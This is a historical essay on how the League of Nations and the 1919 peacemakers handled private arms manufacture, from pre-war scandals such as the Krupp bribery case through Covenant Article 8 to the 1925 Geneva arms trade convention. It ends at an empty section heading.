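# League of Nations Efforts to Supervise or Nationalize Private Arms Manufacture

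## The private arms industry before 1919 and the meaning of state control

For almost twenty years between the world wars, governments argued over whether private companies should go on making weapons. They did so mostly in the League of Nations, an organization of states founded by the victors of the First World War to keep the peace. The League's founding treaty, the Covenant of 1919, committed members to reducing their armaments and, in the same article, described the private manufacture of arms as "open to grave objections". Together, these provisions raise a question that recurs throughout this history, which is whether governments can bind themselves to limit weapons while private firms make them.

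"Private manufacture" here means production by firms that private shareholders own, as opposed to the arsenals and naval dockyards that states ran themselves. Some critics of private manufacture worried that, because shareholders profit from orders, their firms would spread alarm, bribe officials and lobby against any treaty. Taking away the profit should help with that problem. Others worried that a government that does not own the factories may not know what they produce, and so can promise other governments very little. A government could address this second concern by sending in inspectors, without taking the firms from their shareholders.

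### Who made the weapons in 1914

The large powers bought arms from both state factories and private firms. In Germany, as Epkenhans shows in *Military-Industrial Relations in Imperial Germany, 1870–1914*, state arsenals and dockyards supplied rifles, guns and ships alongside private firms, the most important of which was Krupp of Essen. Krupp was bigger than any British rival, according to *Brothers in Arms?*, a history by Arming All Sides, who oppose the arms trade. The leading British firms were Armstrong, Whitworth & Co. on the Tyne, which had held War Office contracts since 1854, and Vickers, which entered the business only in 1888 but had nearly caught up with Armstrong by 1914. Schneider of Le Creusot was the chief private firm in France. In the United States, Bethlehem Steel of Pennsylvania made armour plate and heavy guns. Governments had been turning more to such companies for half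 a century. Marchisio's *Battleships and Dividends* traces how the British and Italian navies moved from relying on public arsenals and yards in the 1860s to relying on private firms by 1914.

Lloyd-Jones and Lewis's *Armaments Firms, the State Procurement System, and the Naval Industrial Complex* gives yearly figures for Britain, taken from the reports of the Director of Army Contracts. The figures cover guns and munitions but not ships' hulls.

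| Financial year | Navy orders: state factories / private firms (£m) | Private share | Army orders: state factories / private firms (£m) | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–01 (South African War) | 1.8 / 1.5 | 45.5% | 2.6 / 11.6 | 81.7% |
| 1907–08 (lull) | 1.2 / 0.8 | 40.0% | 1.1 / 1.4 | 56.0% |
| 1913–14 (naval race) | 1.5 / 5.2 | 77.6% | 1.1 / 0.7 | 38.8% |

The state factories' naval work stayed between £1.1 million and £1.8 million for fifteen years, and nearly all the change was in work done by private firms. Britain was in effect using these firms as reserve capacity, and they needed other work between emergencies. Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who ran ordnance at Vickers, complained that the firm had enlarged its works for the South African War and then "received practically no further orders from the government". Foreign sales could fill such gaps. Epkenhans argues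 that the German government backed Krupp's exports for much the same reason, because they kept a modern arms industry alive. This complicated disarmament, since a treaty that cut home orders would leave firms with idle plant and a stronger reason to sell abroad, and their own general staffs would want them to survive.

Arms firms also had close ties to their buyers. Armstrong hired a former head of naval intelligence, and the Coventry Ordnance Works, which three shipbuilding firms set up in 1905 to compete with Vickers and Armstrong in heavy guns, hired the Director of Naval Ordnance. Admiral Sir John Fisher, the First Sea Lord and professional head of the navy, wrote, "It's very unpleasant our officers being seduced." Rival firms pooled patents for armour steel and bought nickel together. Some ties crossed borders. Schneider and the Austrian firm Škoda competed against Krupp to expand Russia's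 Putilov works, and *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, notes that French and English owners stood behind the banks that held Škoda's shares.

It is less clear than critics assumed whether all this produced excessive profits. Vickers's net profits tripled between 1908 and 1913 and Armstrong's doubled, but private naval orders for guns and munitions rose more than sixfold over roughly the same years, so volume alone could explain the gain. Coventry lost about £390,000 from 1908 to 1911, even though nearly all its machines were on government work by the end of 1910. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis conclude that the contractors did not profiteer.

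### Three scandals

In the winter of 1908–09 the British Admiralty came to believe that Germany was secretly ordering dreadnoughts, the newest type of battleship, ahead of its published programme. It expected Germany to have 17, perhaps 21, by the spring of 1912, against Britain's 18, but Germany had ten by then. The public took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and the government, which had ordered two dreadnoughts the year before, agreed to order four and then four more.

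H. H. Mulliner, the manager of the Coventry works, had been warning the government since May 1906 that Krupp was enlarging its gun shops. He described these warnings himself in a letter to *The Times* in August 1909, and later critics took the letter as proof that a contractor short of orders had frightened the nation into buying arms. Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare* still gives roughly this account and adds that Winston Churchill later admitted the claims were entirely false.

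The Admiralty's papers do not support this. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* found that officials distrusted Mulliner from the start. The Controller of the Navy noted on Mulliner's 1906 letter that confirmation "from an unprejudiced source is desirable", and the Admiralty already knew about the building at Essen. The alarm came mainly from British naval attachés in Berlin, and it was partly true. In March 1909 Admiral Tirpitz, the German navy minister, admitted that he had promised two contracts months early. But it was wrong to infer that ships begun early would be finished early, since neither of these two was.

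So Mulliner did not create the scare. The industry as a whole looks less innocent, because the Admiralty used Dawson of Vickers to check its attaché's reports. He toured a Hamburg yard, walked out on the ice at Danzig to look at another, and passed on figures for Krupp's nickel purchases. Nothing suggests that he lied, and he was right about the early start at Danzig. But the British state was relying on one of its two largest naval suppliers to help it decide how much to buy. Coventry was still waiting for orders in July 1909, when an MP asked about its idle plant and the minister offered only a trial order for guns, according to Hansard (1909), the record of parliamentary debates.

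The facts of the Krupp case are less in doubt. In November 1912 Karl Liebknecht, a Social Democratic deputy in the German Reichstag, received an anonymous packet of 17 confidential reports from Krupp's Berlin office and gave it to the war minister. Investigators then found 741 such reports at Essen, from three years alone. Bösch (2005), in *Krupps „Kornwalzer“*, reconstructs the method from the court records. In 1906 Krupp had sent Maximilian Brandt, who had worked in the army's artillery administration, to Berlin. Brandt took old comrades out for beer, bought them theatre tickets and gave them ten or twenty marks for a good item. In return he got competitors' prices and trial results, and word of what the army would want next.

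In 1913 a military court sentenced seven army men to terms ranging from three weeks' arrest to six months in prison. A civilian court gave Brandt four months for bribery, which he had already served on remand, and fined one director 1,200 marks for abetting him. Krupp paid the fine. The courts established systematic bribery in a purchasing office but did not try to establish that Krupp worked for war. Liebknecht had told the Reichstag that German arms firms planted false reports in the French press to drive up armaments. When he began to testify that Krupp bribed foreign newspapers, the judges cut him off.

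The political effects went beyond the verdicts. In June 1913 the Reichstag passed a resolution, proposed by two non-socialist parties, that state works should supply war material as far as practicable. The government responded by appointing a commission of inquiry, and the minister in charge privately told colleagues that it must be arranged to prevent any discussion of abuses. Krupp warned of 100,000 lost jobs and of falling behind foreign technology. By 1914 even moderate supporters of state production had abandoned the idea.

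Liebknecht was also involved in the third affair. In January 1914 he defended a former Siemens employee who had blackmailed the company with letters about its bribes to senior Japanese officers and officials. The Berlin court jailed the man for two years and refused to have the letters read out, but the scandal still broke in Tokyo and soon spread to the British firm Vickers. Prosecutors charged three directors of Mitsui, Vickers' agents, with passing £40,000 to Vice-Admiral Matsumoto over the contract for the cruiser *Kongō*; the agents' total commission was reportedly £115,000, according to the Evening Star's *The Japanese Crisis* (1914). The cabinet had already resigned in March to take responsibility for the affair, according to the Japanese official archive JACAR. With that resignation the navy lost £6.5 million, because the previous year's budget automatically came back into force,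 as Papers Past's *Japanese Crisis* explains.

Convictions followed, and the Manawatu Times's *Japanese Naval Scandals* (1914) reported a three-year sentence and an order to repay about 400,000 yen. It named the convicted man as Matsuo, the retired admiral who had acted as go-between, but probably meant Matsumoto, since the Oamaru Mail's *Japanese Naval Scandal* (1914) reports that Matsuo received two years in July, along with Mitsui's managing director. A rear-admiral received 54 months in September, according to the Northern Advocate's *Japanese Naval Scandals* (1914).

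### What "state control" could mean

After 1919 nearly all critics of the arms firms asked for "control", but they used the word for proposals that had little in common. These proposals are easiest to follow in order from the mildest to the most drastic.

The lowest degree of state control is publicity, the League's word for compulsory publication of figures on arms orders, production and trade. It informs voters and other governments but does not regulate ownership, profit or output. Exposure can do serious damage, as the Japanese navy discovered, but it is less effective between governments that distrust each other, as in 1909. Tirpitz eventually disclosed the early contracts and said, truthfully, that the ships would not be ready sooner, but the British government did not believe him. Fisher wrote, "The fact is we must have a large margin against lying!"

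Licensing goes further by making it illegal to manufacture or export arms without the government's permission. Ministers can then block a sale to a country at war, or refuse licences to a firm that pays bribes. Firms remain privately owned and keep their profits. The system is weak because the government that issues the licences is also the firms' customer, and may want them to export so that they survive until the next emergency. Unless a treaty specifies which licences a government must refuse, ministers can approve every application.

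Inspection means sending someone to look at the works. National inspectors report to their own government, so admitting international inspectors, who report to everybody else, is a much larger concession. Before 1914 access was a matter of courtesy. Krupp often let foreign officers in, but the British attaché was twice refused permission to see the Danzig yard, which is why Dawson was standing on the ice. A right of entry would have settled what was on the slipway, but not what the Germans "can do when the need arises", which Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office clerk, thought the important point. An inspector can report spare capacity but cannot remove it. Publicity, licences and inspection are all forms of supervision, meaning control without ownership.

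Nationalization transfers existing private works to the state. It is one way of carrying out abolition, a legal ban on private manufacture; a government could also forbid the firms to make arms and enlarge its own arsenals. Either route leads to a state monopoly, which removes shareholders, agents paid on commission, and rival firms whose prices were worth stealing. Officials open to bribery would remain, since those who took bribes in Berlin and Tokyo already worked for the state. The state's own demand for weapons would also remain. In 1909 the Sea Lords, the admirals on the navy's governing board, threatened to resign if the government did not build more ships.

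State control also poses practical difficulties. Firms like John Brown and Cammell Laird built merchant ships as well as warships, so it would be necessary to define what counts as an arms factory. The state would have to pay for the reserve capacity that private firms had carried between wars. Non-producing states, which import their major weapons, would have to apply to a foreign government instead of choosing among competing companies. A country acting alone might also lose its export trade to others. The terms of reference for Britain's 1935 Royal Commission on the subject included whether to act alone or with other countries, according to Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial*.

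Internationalization would put arms factories, including state-owned ones, under the joint ownership or direction of many states. It is the only one of the five that would affect a government's power to arm independently, since no single government would decide what the factories made. But each factory would still be on some country's territory, and that country's army could seize it on the first day of a war.

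Limits on how many weapons a state may hold (quantitative limitation) and on their type or size (qualitative limitation) require an agreement separate from supervision or nationalization. Even a fully nationalized industry can arm a country without limit. Treating state control as a precondition for disarmament therefore means claiming that governments will not agree on such limits, or will not keep to them, while private arms firms are in business.

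### How a League convention became binding

The League could not order its members to do any of this. Its Assembly, in which every member state had one vote, met each year in Geneva to debate and recommend. The smaller Council, where great powers held permanent seats beside a changing group of elected members, met several times a year and had to draw up plans for disarmament. Both bodies needed unanimity on most matters of substance. Advisory commissions, some made up of military officers and others mainly of civilians, wrote the drafts. These then went to a conference of governments, which could include countries outside the League such as the United States. If the delegates agreed on a text, they signed it as a convention. The convention bound only the states that went on to ratify it, that is, confirm it through their own constitutional procedures, and usually only after a minimum number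 had done so. A country with large arms works could therefore sit on every commission, sign the convention and remain free by not ratifying it, which gave its competitors good reason to wait as well.

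## 1919: from Wilson's ban to the "grave objections" of Article 8

The Covenant's clause on private manufacture began as a ban proposed by Edward House, the closest adviser to U.S. President Woodrow Wilson. House drew up a plan for the League, dated 16 July 1918 in the U.S. State Department's *Proposals for a League of Nations*, under which only states would make war materials. Wilson rewrote the plan within a month, and his *Draft Covenant* still has "H. 21" beside the disarmament article, meaning article 21 of House's plan. Under that article, member states were to promise that arms and munitions "shall not be manufactured by private enterprise or for private profit".

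Wilson's single-sentence ban would have abolished private arms manufacture. The words "or for private profit" seem to extend it to state factories run by contractors for gain. But Wilson did not define munitions, set a date for compliance, or mention compensation for shareholders.

The ban would also have taken effect before any disarmament. Wilson's draft directed the League's delegates to prepare plans for reducing armaments "at once", but a plan would bind governments "when, and only when, unanimously approved". The ban needed no further approval, so a state that joined the League would have had to end private manufacture even if governments never agreed to reduce their armaments. Of all the texts of 1919, the draft comes closest to making abolition a first step towards disarmament, though Wilson did not write that reduction had to wait for abolition.

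### How the ban disappeared

A commission of delegates from fourteen states, chaired by Wilson, produced the first agreed text in February 1919. It worked from a composite draft by two legal advisers, the American David Hunter Miller and the Briton Cecil Hurst. Miller later printed the successive versions in *The Drafting of the Covenant*. One version that reached the newspapers had already weakened the ban. The parties still agreed that private enterprise should not make munitions, but they left the League's executive to work out how to end the practice.

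Woodrow Wilson (1919), in *Address at the Third Plenary Session of the Peace Conference in Paris*, read out the Commission's finished draft on 14 February. The draft no longer contained the ban. In its place were a statement that private manufacture "lends itself to grave objections" and a provision for the Executive Council to advise on preventing its evil effects. The clause barely changed over the next two months, despite public criticism, hearings for thirteen neutral states and five more meetings of the Commission. "Lends itself to" became "is open to", and a reference to "countries" that could not make their own arms became one to "Members of the League". All the significant weakening therefore took place before the public saw an official text.

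It is harder to establish who weakened the president's proposal. M. Florence Wilson, in *Documentary History of the Treaty of Peace*, a clause-by-clause account based on the Commission's minutes, calls the paragraph "considerably tempered down" but does not name the delegate who asked for the change or give a reason. She reports that Article 8 caused the "most energetic discussion of the Commission", and other strong commitments in the president's draft were also weakened or dropped. He had wanted to abolish conscription. The Italians persuaded him to accept an inquiry into the idea instead, then Léon Bourgeois of France called compulsory service "a fundamental issue of Democracy", and the February text does not mention it. The Japanese delegation replaced "domestic safety", the level to which states were to disarm, with "national safety", which allows a government to take account of foreign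 enemies as well as riots.

Delegates were guarding their governments' freedom so broadly that this alone probably explains the loss of the ban. Florence Wilson mentions no lobbying by arms firms. The producing states may have wanted to protect contractors they relied on in emergencies, as Britain had relied on Vickers and Armstrong, but this is a guess.

Portugal and Romania obtained the proviso at the end of the paragraph, which requires the Council to take account of members that cannot make the arms they need. It is the only part of the paragraph whose sponsors are known. Presumably the two countries' difficulty was that abolishing private manufacture would have left importers dependent on foreign governments, which can refuse a sale for political reasons or ask for something in return. The problem would have been worse in wartime, because the 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in naval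 war barred neutral governments from supplying war material to a country at war but did not require them to stop private firms from doing so. Without those firms, an importing state under attack would have had no lawful neutral supplier.

An exemption from the ban would not have solved this, because a country with no arms factories had nothing to exempt and needed private factories abroad to stay open. The importers' objection therefore applied to abolition in any country, at least without some guarantee that producing governments would sell to them. The objection may have done more to defeat the ban than the mild wording of the proviso suggests, but Florence Wilson credits the two delegations only with the proviso.

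### What paragraph 5 obliges anyone to do

The final text of paragraph 5 (some writers number it 4, because they count the earlier paragraphs differently), reprinted in *Twentieth-Century International Organization*, has two sentences. In the first, the members of the League agree that private manufacture "is open to grave objections", which is an opinion. Elsewhere in the Covenant, "agree" introduces a promise, as in Article 12, where members agree "in no case to resort to war" until three months after an award or report on their dispute. *The Private Manufacture of Arms and its “Evil Effects” under International Law* (2012), a legal commentary, concludes that the sentence on private manufacture "falls short of creating an obligation on states". It contrasts this with a 1950 ruling in which the International Court of Justice held that a duty to control the arms traffic in South-West Africa,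 imposed under the League, had outlived the League. Paragraph 5 contained no comparable duty that could survive.

The drafters did not list the objections either. The same commentary found little about this in the drafting records and supposes that they wanted to stop manufacturers from pushing states into arms races for profit. That is reasonable, but a government worried only about bribery like Krupp's could have signed the same words. The League's first inquiry had to compile a list in the 1920s, and a British Royal Commission was still examining the objections in 1935.

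Under the second sentence, the Council "shall advise how the evil effects attendant upon such manufacture" can be avoided. This obliged only the Council, and only to give advice, with no deadline. Because the Council had to be unanimous, any of the great producing powers could block advice that threatened its own industry. Governments were also free to ignore any advice the Council gave.

The subject of the advice had also changed. In the version that reached the newspapers, the executive had to advise how to end private manufacture, while under the final text it had to advise how to prevent its evil effects. Abolition was one possible answer, but the Council could also meet its duty by recommending that governments license their firms or publish arms orders. Supporters of abolition could still argue that no milder remedy would prevent the evil effects completely, because the wording left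 that question open.

The proviso, "due regard being had to the necessities" of members that could not arm themselves, also gave importers limited protection, because the Council had to consider their needs but did not have to satisfy them. Article 4 protected them better by letting any member sit on the Council while it discussed matters specially affecting that member's interests. When the South African delegate Jan Smuts asked whether such temporary members would vote, Lord Robert Cecil of Britain answered that they should. Since decisions had to be unanimous, Portugal or Romania could claim a seat for a debate on private manufacture and then veto the result.

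A member could therefore keep all its private arms firms, unlicensed and uninspected, without breaking paragraph 5. Even sympathetic readers at the time thought the clause amounted to little. The Women's International League (W.I.L.), a peace organization, welcomed the February draft for "the consideration of the restriction of the private manufacture of arms", and the draft offered little more than that.

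### Reduction as a separate duty

The first four paragraphs of Article 8 deal with reducing armaments and do not mention who owns the arms factories. The members recognize that peace requires reducing armaments "to the lowest point consistent with national safety" and with joint action to enforce international obligations. The Council must draw up plans that take each state's geography and circumstances into account, submit them to the governments, and reconsider them at least every ten years. Governments may reject a plan, but once they adopt one, they may not exceed its limits without the Council's agreement.

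A recommendation on reduction could thus become a binding limit, though slowly. Paragraph 5 provided no way to make the Council's advice on private firms binding. Governments could adopt a reduction plan before the Council gave that advice, and the Council could give it even if no plan existed.

The drafters presumably saw a connection between private manufacture and disarmament, since they dealt with both in the same article. But the article also contains paragraph 6, on exchanging information, and nobody takes its position there to mean that reduction must wait until the exchange is complete. Both paragraph 6 and the paragraph on private manufacture make more sense as aids to reduction than as conditions for it.

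Paragraph 6 imposed a firmer duty concerning private industry than paragraph 5 did. Members "undertake to interchange full and frank information" about their armaments and programmes, and about industries that they could adapt to war. A government therefore had to report on such shipyards and chemical works even if they were privately owned. The duty was still weaker in one respect than in Wilson's draft, which had called for "full and frank publicity" that would have informed voters. The final text requires only that governments inform each other.

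The French did not trust governments to tell each other the truth, and repeatedly pressed the Commission for an international body to check. As a concession, Cecil proposed what became Article 9, under which a permanent commission would advise the Council but could not act on its own initiative. The article was in the February draft, but it did not satisfy the French. At the last plenary session in April they were still asking for a committee to ascertain the facts about armaments, programmes and "such of their industries as are adaptable to warlike purposes", which the conference refused.

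British defenders of the result argued that many states would not tolerate inspectors, and that inspection would go against the good faith on which the League rested. They also thought inspection would be useless, because no country could hide preparations for a large war and no inspector would find a new gas or explosive. Britain's own Factory Acts, they said, showed that inspection needed a large staff and still missed a great deal. The last two points are stronger than the first. But they apply equally to state arsenals, so they also weaken the hope that public ownership alone would let other governments know what a country was making.

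House and Wilson wanted to ban private arms manufacture, while the French proposed to allow it under inspection. The conference accepted neither proposal.

### Germany's approved factories

The victors set much more exact terms for Germany. The Covenant formed the first part of the Treaty of Versailles, signed on 28 June 1919, and the fifth part disarmed Germany. It allowed an army of 100,000 men and fixed the army's equipment down to 204 field guns and 84 howitzers. Under Article 168, Germany could make arms, munitions and war material only in factories whose location the principal Allied governments had approved, and the Allies could restrict the number of these factories. Within three months, Germany had to close all other establishments for making, storing or designing war material.

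Article 168 did not require state ownership, so a private company could go on making guns if the Allies approved its works. State arsenals fared worse in one respect, because the article required them to close, except those that served as depots for the permitted stocks, and required the German government to dismiss their staff. Other articles banned arms imports and exports and gave Allied control commissions the right to inspect. The treaty thus combined supervision by foreign governments with limits on quantity, for public and private factories alike.

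The Treaty of Saint-Germain, which the victors concluded with Austria in September 1919, did require state ownership. It confined Austrian arms production to a single state-owned factory and limited that factory's output to the needs of the small army the treaty allowed. Numerical limits defined disarmament for both Austria and Germany, while ownership was a detail of enforcement that the Allies settled differently for each country.

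These terms were imposed on defeated countries, so they are weak evidence of what governments would need before disarming by choice. Germany had to accept inspectors, which the members of the League had just refused for themselves. Still, the Allies evidently believed that they could disarm a major industrial power without first nationalizing its arms firms. The preamble to the military clauses described German disarmament as making possible "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations", and did not mention ending private manufacture in those nations first.

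None of the 1919 texts makes state control a precondition for disarmament. Wilson's draft put the abolition of private manufacture before disarmament, the final Covenant separated the two subjects, and the Treaty of Versailles combined strict arms limits with private ownership. This does not show that the precondition theory was wrong. The surviving explanation for the ban's removal has too little detail to establish whether the delegates considered the theory and rejected it or just disliked being bound.

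## 1920–1929: the first inquiry and the draft conventions on licences and publicity

The Temporary Mixed Commission, a mainly civilian group that studied disarmament from 1921 to 1924, was the first League body to take up the Covenant's clause on private manufacture. In September 1921 one of its sub-committees listed six objections to private manufacture. Critics of the arms firms quoted the list for the next fifteen years, usually presenting the objections as findings, although the sub-committee had not examined whether they were valid.

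Lord Marley, a Labour peer, read out the six objections in the House of Lords in December 1932, according to Hansard (1932). They were that armament firms had:

1. fomented war scares and persuaded their own countries to adopt warlike policies and buy more arms;
2. tried to bribe government officials at home and abroad;
3. spread false reports about other countries' military and naval programmes, to stimulate spending;
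4. influenced public opinion by controlling newspapers in their own and foreign countries;
5. organized international armament rings;
6. organized international trusts to raise the price of arms to governments.

The fifth and sixth complaints overlap, but the one about rings was that they played one country off against another, while the one about trusts was only that governments paid too much.

The pre-war scandals support some of these charges much better than others. Courts in Berlin and Tokyo had convicted people of the bribery described in the second charge. The pooling of armour patents and joint buying of nickel lend some support to the sixth. The first charge rested largely on Mulliner's warnings, which the Admiralty had distrusted, and the third and fourth on Liebknecht's claims about planted newspaper stories, which the Berlin judges had refused to hear. The sub-committee listed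 all six without separating the stronger charges from the weaker.

All six of the sub-committee's objections describe things a firm might do to win orders. The list omits the concern that a government may not know what the factories on its territory produce, and the claim that governments cannot agree to limit arms while private firms make them. The first objection comes closest to that claim, since a firm that can talk its own government into buying more weapons could presumably talk it out of a treaty, but the sub-committee did not make this argument.

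The sub-committee also listed arguments for keeping private manufacture, but hardly anyone quoted them. Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, complained in 1934 that a campaign pamphlet had suppressed these arguments, but he did not tell the House of Commons what they were. The sub-committee must have considered the needs of countries that could not make their own arms, because Article 8 required the Council to do so. The arguments for private manufacture were strong enough to leave the sub-committee "unable to reach a final conclusion", according to the passage Simon read to the House (Hansard, 1934). It could not recommend abolition or advise governments on how to control the firms if they decided to keep them.

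The only practical result in 1921 was the Assembly's unanimous recommendation of an international conference on private manufacture and the arms trade. According to an account held by the National Library of New Zealand, New Zealand's delegate thought the committee report behind this resolution "disappointing and of not much value", and pointed out that everyone was waiting for the naval conference about to open in Washington. The Dominion's *The Armaments Problem* (1921) reported that Arthur Balfour of Britain had already told the Assembly that the main obstacle to limiting the manufacture of war material was that some countries stayed outside the League and refused to discuss the matter.

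### Findings or allegations

The argument over the status of the list began in Parliament in May 1926. Arthur Ponsonby, a Labour MP, asked what the government would do about the Commission's "condemnation of the evils" of private manufacture. Godfrey Locker-Lampson, a Foreign Office minister, replied that the Commission's report "merely tabulates the objections which have been raised in various quarters", according to Hansard (1926).

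This made little impression. In 1932 Marley presented the list as the Commission's own reasons for wanting action. Another MP, in Hansard's *Private manufacture of armaments*, told the Commons that the charges had become so insistent that the League set up a commission to inquire into them. *The Secret International*, the pamphlet that annoyed Simon, went further and described the six objections as conclusions of a League inquiry. In April 1934 the MP Denville asked whether the League would publish the names of the firm and the officials involved in the bribery. Simon replied that he could find no reference to any evidence having been given, and Denville said he had asked in order to clear up a long-standing annoyance.

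The fullest rebuttal came in a White Paper, a formal statement of government policy, in May 1937, which appears in the League of Nations' *National Supervision of the Manufacture of and Trade in Arms* (1938). The government wrote that many people took the list for the considered judgment of a body that had investigated the matter, but "Nothing of the sort ever happened." It said the sub-committee had heard no evidence and reached no conclusion, and had written down the criticisms then in circulation along with the arguments on the other side. The government based this on the Royal Commission of 1935–36, which had read the original report and reached the same view.

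The ministers were right on this point, and the campaigners could have known from 1926 that they were wrong. But the correction helped the arms firms less than ministers implied, because a body that heard no evidence could not have established the firms' guilt or innocence. Under the Covenant, the Council was to advise on "evil effects", but the League's first attempt to do so did not establish which effects were real.

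Different abuses need different remedies. A government can withdraw a licence from a firm that pays bribes. Published figures might discredit a false report about a foreign shipyard, but they would do nothing about a cartel. The diplomats of the 1920s did not know how common each abuse was, so they had no particular reason to choose one remedy over another, and they tended to choose whatever the producing states might sign.

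### The arms trade comes first

In 1919 the Allies signed a convention on the arms traffic at Saint-Germain, on the same day as the peace treaty with Austria. It restricted arms exports, especially to Africa and parts of Asia. By September 1922 ten states had ratified or joined it: Brazil, Chile, China, Finland, Greece, Guatemala, Haiti, Peru, Siam and Venezuela. None was a major arms producer. According to the League's *Report of the Temporary Mixed Commission* (1923), Britain said it would ratify when all the other principal powers were ready, and France, Italy and Japan gave similar answers. All four were in effect waiting for the United States, which had signed the convention but not joined the League. In July 1922 the US government replied that it was "in cordial sympathy" with restricting the traffic but could not approve this convention.

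The Commission had meanwhile decided that the arms trade and private manufacture were too closely connected to deal with separately. It saw export control as a way to prevent the evils that the Covenant attributed to private firms. Manufacturing licences would close a gap in export control by stopping anyone from making weapons without the government's knowledge. The Commission also saw no point in pursuing either subject until the Americans explained what they would accept. The Council wrote to Washington in May 1923, and in July the American legation in Berne answered that the matter was under consideration.

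When the Commission returned to the arms trade in 1924, it considered the Saint-Germain convention and two drafts, one from the Marquis de Magaz, a Spanish admiral, and one from Léon Jouhaux, the French trade union leader. The Assembly had told it to choose a text that all states, especially the great producing countries, were likely to approve. It therefore built on Saint-Germain, changing it to suit the United States and adding some ideas from the other two drafts, according to the India Office Records' *Arms Traffic Convention*. The states with the most to lose from strict rules thus had the most influence over the draft before the conference met.

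The US State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Gibson)* instructed Hugh Gibson, the American diplomat at the Commission's meetings, to receive information but not to help draft anything. The United States would not place itself "in any manner under the direction or supervision of the League", so the draft's central office for collecting information would be a problem if the League Council set it up. The Department also disliked a clause that would have kept arms from peoples under the "tutelage" of another power, because Americans were "a nation born of revolution" and might one day want to sell weapons to people fighting for their freedom.

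A third American worry was that any system of licences might compromise neutrality. Neutral governments could let private firms sell weapons to a country at war only because the governments were not the sellers, and a government that licensed each sale might no longer be able to claim this. Lord Robert Cecil put the question to the League's lawyers and proposed that the convention declare that granting a licence would not breach neutrality. Governments therefore had their own reasons for keeping arms firms at a distance.

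### National control of manufacture

The same 1924 report contains the Commission's first positive advice on private manufacture. A committee had examined a draft convention and divided over whether to prohibit private manufacture and who should control it. The majority decided to leave prohibition out of consideration because the committee's task was to examine a convention for controlling private manufacture. The Paris peace conference had dropped Wilson's proposed ban in 1919 for reasons that remain obscure, and the sub-committee of 1921 had declined to judge the question, so in five years no League body had rejected prohibition on its merits.

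On the second question, the majority wanted control to be "exclusively national though based on principles common to all countries". It reasoned that trade crosses frontiers, whereas manufacture takes place inside one country, so that country's government should regulate and inspect it. The full Commission agreed in July 1924.

This reasoning fits the 1921 list badly, because four of the six objections concern bribes abroad, foreign newspapers or associations of firms from several countries. A French inspector at Le Creusot would have had no authority over Schneider's partners at Škoda. Governments had refused international inspectors in 1919 but would accept national control, and the Commission supplied a principle to justify it.

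The commission also showed more confidence than the evidence allowed. In 1921 it could not advise on how to control the firms, but by 1924 it was recommending a convention, arguing that governments could prevent the evil effects of private manufacture through national controls based on common principles. According to India Office Records, the controls were meant to prevent unauthorized manufacture, which would complete the convention on the arms trade, and to prevent "improper and corrupt practices" in the buying of war material. Every government would keep the right to get its weapons from private firms or state factories.

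The Commission still had to decide which products to control. Its military counterpart, the Permanent Advisory Commission, had defined war material in 1922 as material "exclusively designed for war" and warned that nobody could list all of it. For the trade draft, its officers sorted weapons into three categories. The first contained arms designed only for war, the second arms with some military use, such as good sporting rifles, and the third everything else. The Commission proposed to control manufacture only in the first category. This simplified the rules but mostly left out the shipyards and chemical works that could switch to war production, although Article 8 required governments to report on such industries.

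### The conference of 1925 and the importers' complaint

In March 1925 the British Foreign Secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the Commons that work on a manufacture convention would stop until the results of the arms trade conference were known (Hansard, 1925). Forty-four delegations attended the conference, which met in Geneva for six weeks. On 17 June 1925 it concluded three agreements (The Trench, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2025), including the protocol against poison gas and bacteriological warfare and the Convention for the Supervision of the International Trade in Arms.

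The convention had two main devices. Governments would allow exports of weapons of war only to other governments, and only under a licence or an export declaration that the exporting state had checked. They would also publish regular figures for this trade, allocated by country of origin or destination, as the text in the League's *Conference for the Supervision of the International Trade in Arms* (1925) specifies. The convention expanded the three categories of the draft to five:

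- arms made only for war;
- arms with both military and other uses;
- warships;
- aircraft and their engines;
- explosives, and arms without military value.

Publishing figures only for arms that crossed a frontier would have exposed countries that imported their weapons more than countries that made their own. If a country bought all its artillery abroad, its suppliers would publish every gun they sent, and a hostile neighbour could add up the returns to learn how many guns the country had acquired that year. If the neighbour made its own guns, none of them would appear in the returns, even though both governments had signed the same promise.

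On 7 May 1925, in the first week of the conference, the Greek delegates proposed a resolution to base the convention on equal treatment of producing and non-producing countries. Lord Onslow, the chief British delegate, described the discussion in a telegram in the India Office Records' *Arms Traffic Convention* (1925). El Salvador opposed postponing the question, while Brazil suggested debating it immediately and voting later. Onslow objected that immediate discussion would be useless because many delegates would have no instructions, and most of his colleagues agreed. The president of the conference undertook to persuade the Greeks to wait.

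Romania's delegate raised a more specific fear with Onslow, saying his government was seriously concerned that the purchases of small countries on Russia's border would be published while Russia kept its own secret. Russia was outside the League and absent from the conference, so even a treaty with equal terms for all would not have bound it to publish. The final text therefore allowed Romania, Poland, Finland, Estonia and Latvia to withhold their figures until Russia joined the convention. A similar exemption for all importers was not possible, because without their purchases there would have been almost nothing to publish.

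Other countries objected to unequal treatment under the convention's "special zones", where stricter rules applied. The zones were a legacy of the effort to keep guns out of colonial Africa and Asia. British officials had considered dropping the word "prohibited" to make the arrangement more attractive to Turkey and Persia. Persia sent a delegation to contest its treatment, and Britain's own High Commissioner in Iraq protested when the conference put Iraq in a zone.

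Governments could meet the Greek demand only by dropping publicity from the trade convention or by extending it to weapons that never left the country that made them. Extending it meant publishing figures for manufacture. In June 1925 the conference took up a declaration that asked governments to give early attention to the international aspect of arms manufacture, and in December the Council appointed a committee of inquiry to prepare a new convention. Private manufacture had therefore returned to the League's agenda mainly because small states wanted to know what large ones were producing, and the six charges of 1921 had little to do with its return.

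The trade convention needed fourteen ratifications and never came into force. The Trench calls the gas protocol, which the delegates had separated from the main convention, the League's only arms control agreement. The convention had some influence on national law, since the United States told the League in 1937 that its legislation would let it comply with practically all the provisions. But as a treaty it failed much as Saint-Germain had. Exporters had little reason to accept restrictions before their competitors did, nor did importers have much reason to accept publicity that did not apply to exporters.

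### Publicity without a treaty

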